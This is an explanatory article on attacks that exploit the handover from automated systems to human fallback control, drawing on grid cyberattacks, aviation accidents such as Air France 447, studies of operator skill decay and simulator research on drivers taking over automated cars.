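# Attacks that exploit the handover from automated systems to degraded human control

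## What is an attack on the handover, and what must be true for it to work?

In December 2016, hackers cut off electricity in the Kyiv region, and staff restored it in just over an hour by switching to manual operation. SecurityWeek reported in *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* that the industrial security company Dragos later concluded the hackers were probably counting on that restoration to damage grid equipment, because they had also tried, unsuccessfully, to disable the devices that protect the equipment from excess current.

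An attack on the handover targets a system in which a machine normally does a job and a person stands ready to take over if it fails. The adversary makes the machine fail or stop at a moment when the person will do the job badly. The harm can come entirely from the person doing the job worse than the machine did, so the adversary does not have to make the machine do anything dangerous. Cars, airliners, power grids, hospitals, water utilities and robotaxi fleets all rely to some degree on people as backups.

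### Terms

The US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors standard (*Automation*, 2003) defines automation as a device or system performing on its own a function that a person formerly carried out. *What to Automate* (2013) quotes a nearly identical definition from the researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley. Because people once did the work, it seems natural to keep them as the backup, even when years have passed since any of them did it regularly.

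A *fallback* is the person, simpler machine or safe stop that takes over when the automation stops. For automated driving, the CCAM Taxonomy's *Driving automation fallback* (2025) reproduces an international vocabulary that allows two forms. Either a person resumes driving, or the vehicle brings itself to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable state that is usually a stop. The fallback begins when the vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for or when something it needs for driving fails. The narrower term *handover* means the passage of control from an automated system to a person.

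*Operational technology* is the computers and networks that run physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and valves. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also includes building controls and transport systems. It recommends that such systems step down gradually when something goes wrong, from full automation to an "emergency operation" in which operators do more, and then to "manual operation" with no automation. NIST's general catalogue of security controls also lists "fallback to a manual mode" among the actions that a contingency plan may include, alongside modes reserved for when the organisation is under attack (*CP-2*, reproduced by CSF Tools). Manual work is therefore often the official plan for a cyberattack, and anyone who reads the plan knows that control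 will pass to human operators.

The person who takes over may get a system in *degraded mode*, meaning that it has lost some functions, such as remote control, displays or alarms. One form that recurs throughout the public record of attacks on industry is *loss of view*, in which operators cannot see what their equipment is doing. In MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, the entry *Loss of View* (2020) limits the term to a sustained or permanent loss that someone has to fix on site, by restarting equipment or running it by hand. A separate entry, *Denial of View*, covers temporary losses, where the display comes back once the interference ends. Several US water utilities suffered a loss of view in 2026, when they could no longer monitor equipment such as water towers. The physical process may carry on normally during such a loss. *Loss of control* is worse. In the entry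 of that name (2020), operators cannot issue any commands even after the interference has stopped.

### Four conditions

An adversary who wants to do harm through a handover needs four things to be true.

1. The adversary can trigger the fallback. This may take much less than control of the system, since careful designers build automation to stop when its inputs no longer make sense. The more readily it stops, the easier this condition is to meet.
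2. The person performs worse than the automation did, at that task and at that moment, for instance through lack of practice or because they were not following what the machine was doing.
3. There is too little time, or there are too few people, to make up the difference.
4. The resulting errors matter.

All four conditions must hold at the same time. A control room that switches to paper and telephones may meet the first two and still come to no harm, because its staff have all afternoon and can call in colleagues. The same staff, with the same skills, might fail if they had only thirty seconds. The second and third conditions are therefore best judged together, by asking whether the people available can do the job well enough in the time available. The fourth depends on the process under control, since the same lapse of attention may delay an invoice or a brake application, with very different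 consequences.

The second condition is also the hardest to settle from a design document. In *A View from the Cockpit*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) studied how airline pilots respond to interference with their instruments, and pointed out that a crew's response can amplify an attack's effects, cancel them entirely, or fall anywhere in between. Determining the consequences of such an attack therefore requires observing how people respond to it, as well as examining the electronics.

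### Why safety analysis can miss the threat

Industries with dangerous equipment already study what happens when automation fails. When failures follow from unpredictable events, such as an odd combination of inputs or several operator errors, analysts often assume that those events are independent or random. *Cybersecurity in the Safety Life-cycle* (Thomas, 2015) describes this assumption and argues that it does not hold once an attack is credible, because an attacker might be able to create any pattern of unlikely events they want.

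An invented example shows how much can hang on this. Suppose that a person takes over from a machine and that conditions are easy 98% of the time. In easy conditions the person gets 0.1% of handovers wrong. In the remaining 2% of the time conditions are hard (darkness, heavy traffic, an alarm already sounding) and the person gets 50% wrong. If the machine fails at random moments, the overall error rate is

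0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01098, or about 1.1%.

If an adversary causes the failures, and only in hard conditions, the error rate is 50%. The person, the machine and the training are the same in both cases.

| Per 1,000 handovers | In easy conditions | In hard conditions | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures at random moments | 980 | 20 | about 11 |
| Failures at chosen moments | 0 | 1,000 | 500 |

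The adversary has made errors about 46 times as common. This ratio cannot exceed one divided by the share of time that conditions are hard, which here is 1/0.02 = 50. If hard conditions are rarer, the limit is higher, and they also affect the average error rate less. Someone who tested this system with 100 handovers at random moments would expect only two in hard conditions and would have a 13% chance of seeing none. Training that removed every error in easy conditions would lower the error rate at random moments from 1.1% to 1.0%, but would not change the 50% error rate under attack.

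The adversary's timing does not have to be perfect. If only one in ten of the failures they cause happens in hard conditions, the error rate is still 5.1%, more than four times the random figure. But they do need some way to tell when conditions are hard. Anyone can see that it is dark or rush hour, but usually not that an operator is tired, so the 50% figure is an upper limit for an adversary who knows everything relevant.

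An attacker can exploit the timing of a fallback even when it involves no person. The University of York's guidance *Impact of security on safety* gives the example of an attacker who picks an opportune moment to apply an automated vehicle's emergency brake when there is no need to stop, and notes that the middle of a traffic junction could be a hazardous place to stop.

An adversary can choose when failures happen and can also cause many at once. Suppose each of three backup pumps is out of action on one day in a thousand. If their failures are independent, all three are out together on one day in a billion (0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001), and a designer might reasonably stop worrying. But the failures are not independent if one person can stop all three pumps. *Safety Versus Security* (Clements and StJohn-Green, 2023), a conference paper on the nuclear industry, gives the coordinated failure of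 every redundant pump as an example of an effect that safety analysts would call improbable but that an intelligent adversary could aim for. It adds that nuclear safety analysis typically excludes malicious action, and that it assumes the system is as its designers specified, whereas an attacker is very likely to change it. Similarly, a staffing level that is comfortable when machines need help one at a time may be hopeless when they all need it at once.

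Others in the nuclear field share the concern. StJohn-Green (2019), in *If It Is Not Secure, It Is Not Safe*, argued that networked digital technology makes existing safety analysis inadequate for cyber risks. Anderson, Mahanes and colleagues, of Idaho National Laboratory and the International Atomic Energy Agency, warned that current approaches to small modular reactors may lead to a design that puts safety first but has not been shown to be robust to cyberattack.

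A sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, so that the receiver will notice if noise on the line has altered anything. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) explains that this works against accidents but fails against an intelligent adversary, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. Stopping the adversary takes a tool that depends on a secret key. Smith and colleagues see a similar gap in aircraft design, where safety-oriented design deals with random mechanical, electronic or human failure but does not remove the threat of deliberate subversion.

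Not every safety engineer accepts that the gap is wide. In *The Intertwining of Safety and Security*, a message to a mailing list for safety specialists, Driscoll (2016) argued from experience at the aerospace manufacturer Honeywell that under the strictest reliability requirements "Murphy is indistinguishable from Satan". A designer who has to allow for events that rare must already allow for nearly anything an attacker could do. This argument is good for flight computers but weaker for handovers, for two reasons. First, Driscoll made an exception for coordinated attacks on independent components, which covers many failures at once. Second, a person who errs even once in a thousand handovers falls far short of those requirements, so the argument does not cover a system that depends on that person.

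Some methods analyze accidents and attacks together. An attack-fault tree, for example, is a diagram that traces a disaster back to combinations of random component failures and deliberate attack steps. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) adds the order of events to the calculation, so that the attacker's next step can depend on which components have already failed. This matters for handovers because the analysis can then include an attacker who waits until a backup is out of service, when an attack that would normally achieve little may achieve much more.

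### Three classes of attack, and accidents

Public incidents differ in what the attack did to the people who had to take over, and they fall into three classes:

- (a) The attack stops the automation, and people are the rescue. The aluminium producer Norsk Hydro, after malicious software hit some of its production systems, switched to manual operations.
- (b) The attack also hinders the people. In Ukraine in 2015 the attackers shut grid operators out of their own equipment, so that the operators could not recover by their usual means, although, as MITRE ATT&CK records, workers restored much of the power manually.
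- (c) The attack relies on the people's own recovery actions to do the harm. Kyiv in 2016 belongs here if Dragos read the attackers' intentions correctly. False information that leads operators to take a harmful step, which Stouffer and colleagues include among the incidents that operational technology may face, belongs here too.

The letters classify attacks by what the attackers did or tried to do, not by how much damage followed. An attack in class (a) can be ruinous if the manual work goes badly, while the Kyiv attack counts as an attempt at class (c) even though its last stage failed. Dragos thought it unclear whether that stage would have caused physical damage even if it had worked, because other safeguards on the grid might have prevented it. Kyiv therefore provides good evidence that somebody attempted an attack in class (c), but only weak evidence of what one would achieve.

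Accidental failures are a fourth kind of evidence. Smith and colleagues recall a Delta Air Lines flight in March 2011 whose transponder, the device that reports an aircraft's position to others, was not working. Nobody noticed for ten minutes, during which the aircraft flew close to three others. In 2006 two aircraft collided over Brazil, partly because of a failing transponder. Accidents like these show that the weakness is real and can kill, but they are not evidence about whether anyone intends to exploit it. They may also understate what an adversary could do, since accidents happen at moments nobody chose, and in the invented example 98% of such moments are easy.

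### The comparison with downgrade attacks

Downgrade attacks in computer security are closely related to this problem. When two computers open a secure connection, they first agree on which version of the protocol to use, and many still accept old versions so that they can connect to old machines. *What's in a Downgrade?* (Alashwali and Rasmussen, 2018) describes a downgrade attack as one in which an adversary interferes with this negotiation and leads both parties to operate in a weaker mode than they prefer and support. The strong protocol may be sound, but the adversary avoids it by exploiting an alternative that was kept for good reasons. The paper also describes mail servers that are set to "fail open", so that if the attempt to secure the connection fails for any reason, they send the mail unprotected. Their owners prefer unprotected mail to no mail.

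A manual mode resembles the old protocol. It is kept as a fallback for when the better mode fails, it is rarely used, and an adversary can force a switch to it by disabling the better mode, without having to defeat that mode while it is working. Assurances about the automation's quality are then irrelevant, because the automation is no longer running when the harm occurs.

The comparison does not extend to the remedy. The owner of a web server can switch off the old protocol and lose only the few customers who still need it. An electricity company that abolished manual operation would have no fallback when the automation failed, and Idaho National Laboratory says the switch to manual operation helped Kyiv recover quickly. People can also notice that something is odd and try another way, which an obsolete protocol cannot do. How well they do this depends on how recently they did the work themselves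 and how closely they were following it when the automation stopped.

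## Why do people get worse at work that a machine normally does?

Automating a job changes the part that people still do. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how this happens in process plants, where operators had gone from controlling the process by hand to watching a computer do it.

Bainbridge argued that a designer who thinks of operators as unreliable will automate as much as possible, leaving them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, operators watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong. Takeovers are rare, and when one is needed there is probably something wrong with the process, so the operator has to take unusual actions. The operator then needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, she argued. But automation has removed the daily work that kept the operator skilled, and the fault creates extra work. Because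 operators get less practice as automation improves, she concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

While a machine does the work, the person may lose a skill they once had, lose track of what the process is doing, stop checking the machine, or never learn the work at all. Skills fade over months or years, but attention can fail within half an hour, so someone who practised last week may still be a poor backup.

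### Skill decay

*Skill decay* is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. Bainbridge wrote that experienced plant operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with very few adjustments, while inexperienced operators overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. An expert who has spent years watching the automation may have become inexperienced again. Such an operator also has trouble telling whether a swinging output comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy adjustment.

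Some skills fade more than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours each. All 16 had practised flying by hand on basic instruments in their original training, but only two still did so at all. None still practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight management computer, which stores the route and steers the aircraft along it.

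The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well. Each pilot flew with the autopilot, then by hand with a flight director (a display that shows which way to steer), then by hand without one. During arrival and approach, errors in course, speed and altitude did not differ significantly between these conditions. Pilots struggled with speed in the missed approach, the busy phase when a crew abandons a landing and climbs away, and the odds of a speed error were nine times as high with the flight director as without it. Lack of practice does not easily explain this, because far more of the pilots practised with the flight director than without.

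The pilots did worse when they had to do the thinking that the flight management computer normally does for them. All but one could tune a radio beacon and fly to it, so they still knew how to use the equipment, but they lost track of where they were in the procedure and what came next. Seven of the 16 were off by two nautical miles or more in judging where to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed all three phases without any such error.

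Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that normally alerts pilots to such faults.

| Fault | Pilots who remarked on it | Checked other instruments | Strayed from altitude or heading, or approached a stall | Diagnosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Heading indicator wrong | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

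Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many still followed the faulty instrument. During the airspeed failure, half of them set off the stall warning four or more times, and one set it off 13 times. Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills are like riding a bike, because "once you learn them well they tend to stick around". Cognitive skills, in contrast, require a person to stop and think about the situation.

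The experiment had no comparison group of pilots who had spent their careers without automation, so it cannot show by itself that automation caused the weakness. Some of the missing evidence comes from an earlier experiment that Casner and colleagues took as their starting point. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills had lasted surprisingly well, but their cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly.

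Airline pilots are supposed to follow what the computer does rather than sit idle. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the 747 pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the flight management computer on, compared with 5% without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues took this as a sign that pilots who follow the flight closely keep their skills, but there were only 16 pilots, and the correlation might equally arise because some pilots are more conscientious in general.

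### Losing track of the situation

*Situation awareness* means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. People who supervise automation and have lost this awareness, or their readiness to act, are *out of the loop*. Even a perfectly practised operator can be in this state. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over an automated plant at once has no time to do this and must decide on very little information.

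Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the idea by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend decisions. When the expert system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide. Their awareness was most likely low because they had shifted from working things out themselves to taking in what the program offered. People who kept more control over the task lost less awareness, which suggests that partial automation might protect their ability to take over. However, the later paper *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* notes that few studies had systematically compared degrees of automation, and that their results were somewhat mixed.

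Automation can also conceal a fault by compensating for it. *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight* (van den Eijkel, 2023) describes a China Airlines 747 that lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet in 1985. The autopilot steered against the resulting roll, so the crew could not feel how close the aircraft was to going out of control. The captain then switched the autopilot off. This handover exposed the crew to a problem that had been growing for some time, and the aircraft rolled onto its back and fell 30,000 feet before they recovered.

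Van den Eijkel's own experiment gives only weak support for the idea that pilots catch such faults sooner when they fly by hand. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulator through an engine failure and a gradual build-up of ice, both by hand and on autopilot. Detection times did not differ significantly for the engine failure, and the difference for icing was marginal. Pilots who rested their hands on the controls noticed problems significantly sooner. Van den Eijkel suggests that hand-flying may provide clearer cues, but that the autopilot reduces workload and leaves more attention for monitoring.

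### Failing vigilance and overreliance

That spare attention is hard to sustain. Bainbridge cited experiments from around 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The task is also contradictory, because a company installs a computer to make certain decisions better and faster than people do, and then asks a person to check those decisions in real time.

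People come to rely on the machine, especially when it is reliable. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) gives the example of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 that crashed on leaving Detroit in 1987, killing all but one person on board. The plane crashed because the crew had not set the wing flaps and slats properly. They relied on an automatic system to warn them of this and did not check for themselves, and the warning system failed.

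Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described an experiment in which all participants had flight instruments and some also had a computer that prompted them to act. When the computer failed to prompt them about something the gauges clearly showed, they got it wrong about 41% of the time. Participants without the computer missed only 3% of the same events. When the computer prompted an action that the instruments showed was wrong, the error rate was 65%. An adversary who can silence a warning or insert a false one could exploit either tendency.

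The most discussed recent evidence concerns AI in medicine. During a colonoscopy a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer, and AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction (795 patients) with those done without AI in the three months after (648 patients). The same 19 doctors did all of them, and each had already performed more than 2,000.

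Before these doctors began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, the figure was 22.4%. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting list. The centres' workload rose from 795 procedures in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. A different mix of patients or busier doctors could account for some of the decline. Detection fell most at the two centres with the highest initial rates, which might be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The researchers had no data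 on how long the doctors spent looking. They found no drop in advanced adenomas per colonoscopy or in the number of cancers detected. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

If the AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, and Budzyń and colleagues thought it unlikely that their skills would change much in a few months. They suggested that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. This is overreliance carried over into work without the machine, and it could appear much sooner than skill decay. Budzyń and colleagues cited an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less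 during a colonoscopy when they had AI to help.

### Skills never acquired

The 747 pilots and the Polish doctors had all learned their work by hand. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Classroom teaching would not make up for this, because people who learn the theory of a process without practical exercises will probably not understand or remember much of it. She also knew of one automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present, which they could hardly have done if they had never run the plant by hand.

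This mechanism has less direct evidence than the others because most studies recruit experienced people. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result on hand-flying assumes that pilots first master the skill, and that it may no longer hold if airlines and flying schools emphasize hand-flying less. Budzyń and colleagues ask for studies of less experienced doctors. If Bainbridge was right, the existing experiments underestimate how weak the human backup will become as older staff retire.

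### Air France 447

All of these mechanisms may have played a part in the loss of Air France flight 447, an accident that involved no attack. The aircraft left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. The BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, published its final report in 2012.

Shortly after 02:00 UTC, the captain went to rest and left two co-pilots in the cockpit. About eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings disagreed and the autopilot disconnected, as designed. The flight controls also switched to a backup mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

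On Air France Flight 447, one co-pilot took the controls and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds, starting a climb the aircraft could not sustain. The other saw that the speed readings were lost and started reading out messages from the fault display, none of which identified the problem. The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. But 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot ever mentioned it. By the time the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft had stalled. It hit the sea less than three minutes later, killing everyone on board. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* quotes the BEA on the crew's "total loss of cognitive control of the situation".

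The BEA pointed to a lack of practical training in flying by hand at high altitude. The co-pilots had met stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at low altitude, so in part this was a skill they had never acquired. The industry's safety model nevertheless relied on pilots still being able to recognise an approaching stall and remember what to do, although they might meet one only a few times in a career. The crew knew that the autopilot had disconnected but not why. The BEA also thought it likely that the flight director influenced the pilot at the controls. It was displaying commands to keep the nose up, and he may have followed them without checking them against anything else. The BEA reconstructed these events from recorders, and it mostly describes what the pilots were thinking as possible rather than certain.

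The BEA considered the initial surprise of Flight 447's pilots normal for any crew. It also studied earlier cases in which airliners had lost their speed readings in cruise. None of those crews had carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, and nearly all who heard a stall warning had thought it irrelevant, so it would be a mistake to blame the accident on two unusually poor pilots. The earlier crews came through safely, but Flight 447 met the same kind of fault at night, in turbulence, close to its maximum altitude, and with its captain out of the cockpit. A random failure will seldom coincide with all of these conditions, but an adversary who could cause the failure could wait for them.

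### Fewer errors in total

This evidence doesn't show that automation makes work more dangerous overall. Kaber and Endsley had 30 students clear moving targets from a screen at ten levels of automation, and the students overlooked the most targets when they had no automation. According to Boeing figures cited by Van den Eijkel, now almost 30 years old, automated airliners were safer than the generation before them. In colonoscopy, a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials overstate this gain, because doctors may have done worse than usual on the days without AI. At the Polish centres, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than before AI was introduced. But even a smaller gain would matter to patients, and it seems reasonable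 to accept weaker human backup in exchange for much better routine performance.

Whether the exchange is a good one depends on how often the backup has to work. Let *p* be the error rate of a person who does the job every day, *m* the machine's error rate, and *u* the error rate of an out-of-practice person after a handover. If a share *f* of all tasks ends in a handover, the total error rate is

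(1 − *f*) × *m* + *f* × *u*

and, where *m* is below *p* and *p* is below *u*, automation reduces errors as long as *f* is less than (*p* − *m*) / (*u* − *m*).

In an invented example, practised staff get 1% of tasks wrong, the machine 0.1% and out-of-practice staff 20%. Automation then reduces total errors as long as the machine hands over less than about 4.5% of tasks (0.009/0.199). If accidental failures hand over one task in a thousand, the total error rate is 0.12%, about an eighth of the rate before automation. If an adversary also stops the machine for one evening, handing over another thousandth of the year's tasks, the year's error rate rises only to 0.14%, so the automated system still looks far better than the old one. During that evening, however, staff get 20% of tasks wrong, twenty times the rate when they were in practice.

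An operator can therefore be right to automate and still be badly exposed to an attack, and its annual error figures will not show this. Those figures also give every error the same weight. In colonoscopy, a later examination may find an adenoma that a doctor missed, but the crew of flight 447 had less than five minutes to correct their mistakes between the autopilot disconnecting and the aircraft hitting the sea.

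## How well can a driver take back control, and what changes under attack?

A driver on a motorway usually has only seconds to understand a problem, while the crew of flight 447 had a few minutes and much more training. Researchers have often measured handovers in cars, and in some experiments they have staged an attack to see what the driver does.

### Who takes over at each level

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (a car that can drive itself everywhere). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most here because they differ in who or what must respond when the automation fails or reaches its limits.

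| Level | What the car does | What the driver does | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road all the time | The driver, at any moment |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | May do something else, but must be ready to take over when asked | The driver, after a request |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions, and stops safely if it cannot continue | May behave like a passenger | The car |

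A *takeover request* is a signal from the vehicle telling the driver to resume control. A level 2 car may fail without giving one, because the driver is supposed to be watching already. Level 2 therefore depends on prolonged watching, which Bainbridge thought people could not sustain. A level 3 car allows the driver to stop watching, so it depends on the driver resuming control in time. A level 4 car should not need anyone inside it to take over, although a person may still try. Robotaxi companies also employ remote staff to help cars that get stuck.

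### From the request to stable control

Suppose someone in a level 3 car is watching a video when the car meets something it cannot handle. The car beeps and displays a takeover request. The driver puts the video aside, looks up, takes the wheel and moves a foot to the pedals. They are now physically ready to drive, but they may not know why they need to take over or whether there is anything in the next lane. They have to work this out, decide what to do, act, and then steady the car. These steps overlap, and a frightened driver may brake before understanding the situation.

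Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles about this sequence. They define takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input, usually measured as a turn of the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or a press of the brake pedal beyond 10%. Some researchers end the interval earlier, when the driver's hands return to the wheel. Liang and colleagues prefer the later point because drivers get their hands and feet ready in about the same time whatever the situation, perhaps by reflex, so the earlier measure misses much of their thinking.

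The usual baseline is a meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues (2019), who pooled 129 studies. According to Liang and colleagues, it covered 520 takeover cases, with an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. The averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so the overall average is a poor guide to how long any given driver will take.

Takeover times also have a long tail, so a fair number of drivers need much more time than the mean, and a car that allows only for the mean won't give them enough. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues that the review describes, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. At 30 metres a second (108 km/h), a car travels about 28 metres in the extra 0.94 seconds. An adversary could gain that extra delay by attacking during rush hour.

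Most participants in such experiments know that a takeover is coming. Ansar and Farooq (2024) tried to allow for this in *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*, which recorded 304 takeovers by 104 people in a virtual-reality simulator. Drivers who knew what the experiment involved reacted to a takeover request in 2.63 seconds on average. Ansar and Farooq multiplied this by 1.35, a correction borrowed from earlier work on road design, and estimated that surprised drivers would take 3.55 seconds. They did not test this rule of thumb on surprised drivers.

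Simulators may instead overstate takeover times. Liang and colleagues cite records of 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, with manufacturer averages between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. They calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the meta-analysis.

### Why a fast takeover may be a bad one

Drivers take over faster when they have less time. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers who had seven seconds to deal with a problem took over in 2.89 seconds on average, compared with 2.10 seconds for drivers who had five. But Liang and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that tight deadlines produce quick takeovers and poor driving, because people overreact. For example, a driver who brakes as hard as possible when the car beeps will have a short takeover time but may be hit from behind.

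Researchers therefore also measure *takeover quality*, meaning how well the person drives once they have control, but they have not agreed on how to measure it. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators in use, including acceleration, lane position and the smallest gap to a collision. Some of these conflict. For example, a driver can keep a large gap by braking abruptly, but then scores badly on smoothness.

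Ansar and Farooq measured stability in the four seconds after each handover, but they classified requested takeovers as safe or unsafe by reaction time alone, with 3.55 seconds as the limit. They also left out attempts that ended in crashes. A driver who reacted in two seconds and then swerved across the lane would count as safe. Their finding that experience with automated vehicles makes unsafe takeovers less likely therefore shows only that experienced people are more likely to react within the limit.

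An attacker benefits if the driver responds too late, or responds immediately but does the wrong thing. A study that reports only takeover times will miss the immediate but wrong responses.

### How much time a driver gets

The *time budget* is the time between the takeover request and the moment the car reaches the limit of what it can handle. Experimenters have often used seven seconds, though some concluded that this was too short. The studies that Liang and colleagues compared recommended between 5 and 15 seconds. On average, drivers in those studies made their first input after 2.65 seconds and the recommended budget left them another 6.00 seconds, so most of the recommended time comes after the driver has started to act.

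Giving drivers more time helps only up to a point. If a takeover request comes long before any visible problem, drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues suggest that cars predict how long a particular driver will need in a particular situation and add a margin. They consider this promising but say it needs more testing.

UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane keeping on motorways, requires a car whose driver does not respond to a takeover request to wait at least ten seconds from the start of the request before it begins the manoeuvre that brings it to a stop. The regulation originally applied at speeds up to 60 km/h, at which a car covers 167 metres in ten seconds. A 2022 amendment raised the maximum to 130 km/h, at which a car covers 361 metres in that time.

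At 30 metres a second, a driver who takes 3 seconds to respond travels 90 metres before doing anything. If the driver has 10 seconds in total, the car covers 300 metres in that time, which leaves 210 metres to understand the situation and steady the car.

Those 210 metres are useful only if the car keeps driving properly in the meantime. Because a severe failure may prevent this, the regulation lets the car begin stopping immediately after one. The time available after an attack also depends on what the car can still do. If the attack only triggers a takeover request, the driver still has the full ten seconds. If the car can no longer steer, the time depends on how close the next bend or vehicle is. If the driver gets no request, they must first notice that something is wrong, and takeover times measured from a request don't include that delay.

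### Drivers who notice and carry on

In *Evaluating Factors That Impact Situation Awareness and Takeover Responses During Cyberattacks*, Aliebrahimi (2022) studied 20 drivers in a simulated level 2 car at Colorado State University. The drivers did not know the experiment was about cyberattacks, but they knew they had to watch the road and take over if necessary. Each made four drives of about four minutes, in random order, with the car set to 55 mph, and something went wrong in the last minute of every drive.

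| What the driver experienced | Noticed it (of 20) | Stopped the car (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| A bright light repeatedly hid the road ahead | 19 | 13 |
| The car did not respond to a stop sign that had stickers on it | 15 | 10 |
| The instrument panel kept going black | 19 | 0 |
| Traffic lights changed between green and red every two seconds | 19 | 14 |

Over the 80 drives, people stopped the car 37 times, braked without stopping 8 times, changed lanes once and did nothing 34 times. Aliebrahimi counted nine crashes that resulted from doing nothing. Drivers noticed the problem in 72 of the drives but failed to stop in 40 of those, so detection was not the main difficulty. Seven people let the car carry on even though the light hid the road from them. Aliebrahimi thought they trusted the automation too much and did not consider that the light might affect the car's sensors as well as their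 eyes.

Drivers did best at the traffic lights, perhaps because drivers already know what can happen at a junction when the signals make no sense. They had no experience of a blank instrument panel. Three people in the stop sign drive missed the stickers but saw that the car was not going to stop, and stopped it themselves. A driver can respond well without recognising an attack, as long as they notice that the car is doing the wrong thing.

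Aliebrahimi treated a full stop as the safest response in every case. This is debatable in the instrument panel case, because the car was still driving normally and stopping in a traffic lane is dangerous too. A sensible driver might have watched the road more closely and driven on. Participants showed what they had noticed by answering a multiple-choice question after each drive, so some may have guessed correctly. After the first drive, they also had reason to expect something odd, so drivers on an ordinary journey might do worse.

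Aliebrahimi also reported that people who knew more about cybersecurity had better situation awareness. This is weak evidence for teaching drivers about hacking, because only seven of 28 comparisons were statistically significant, in a group of 20 people. The awareness scores also came from questions about such things as the colour of the car behind, and did not measure whether anyone took back control.

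### Taking over a car that was driving well

Doing nothing is sometimes the right response. Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023, *Under pressure*) put 37 drivers in a simulated level 3 car at Coventry University and gave them a word-search puzzle to do while the car drove along a motorway. In one drive, the turn signals failed with no warning as the car overtook another vehicle. In another, a ransom message appeared on the central screen during an overtake, addressing the driver by name and demanding £200 in Bitcoin. The car drove correctly throughout and never asked anyone to take over.

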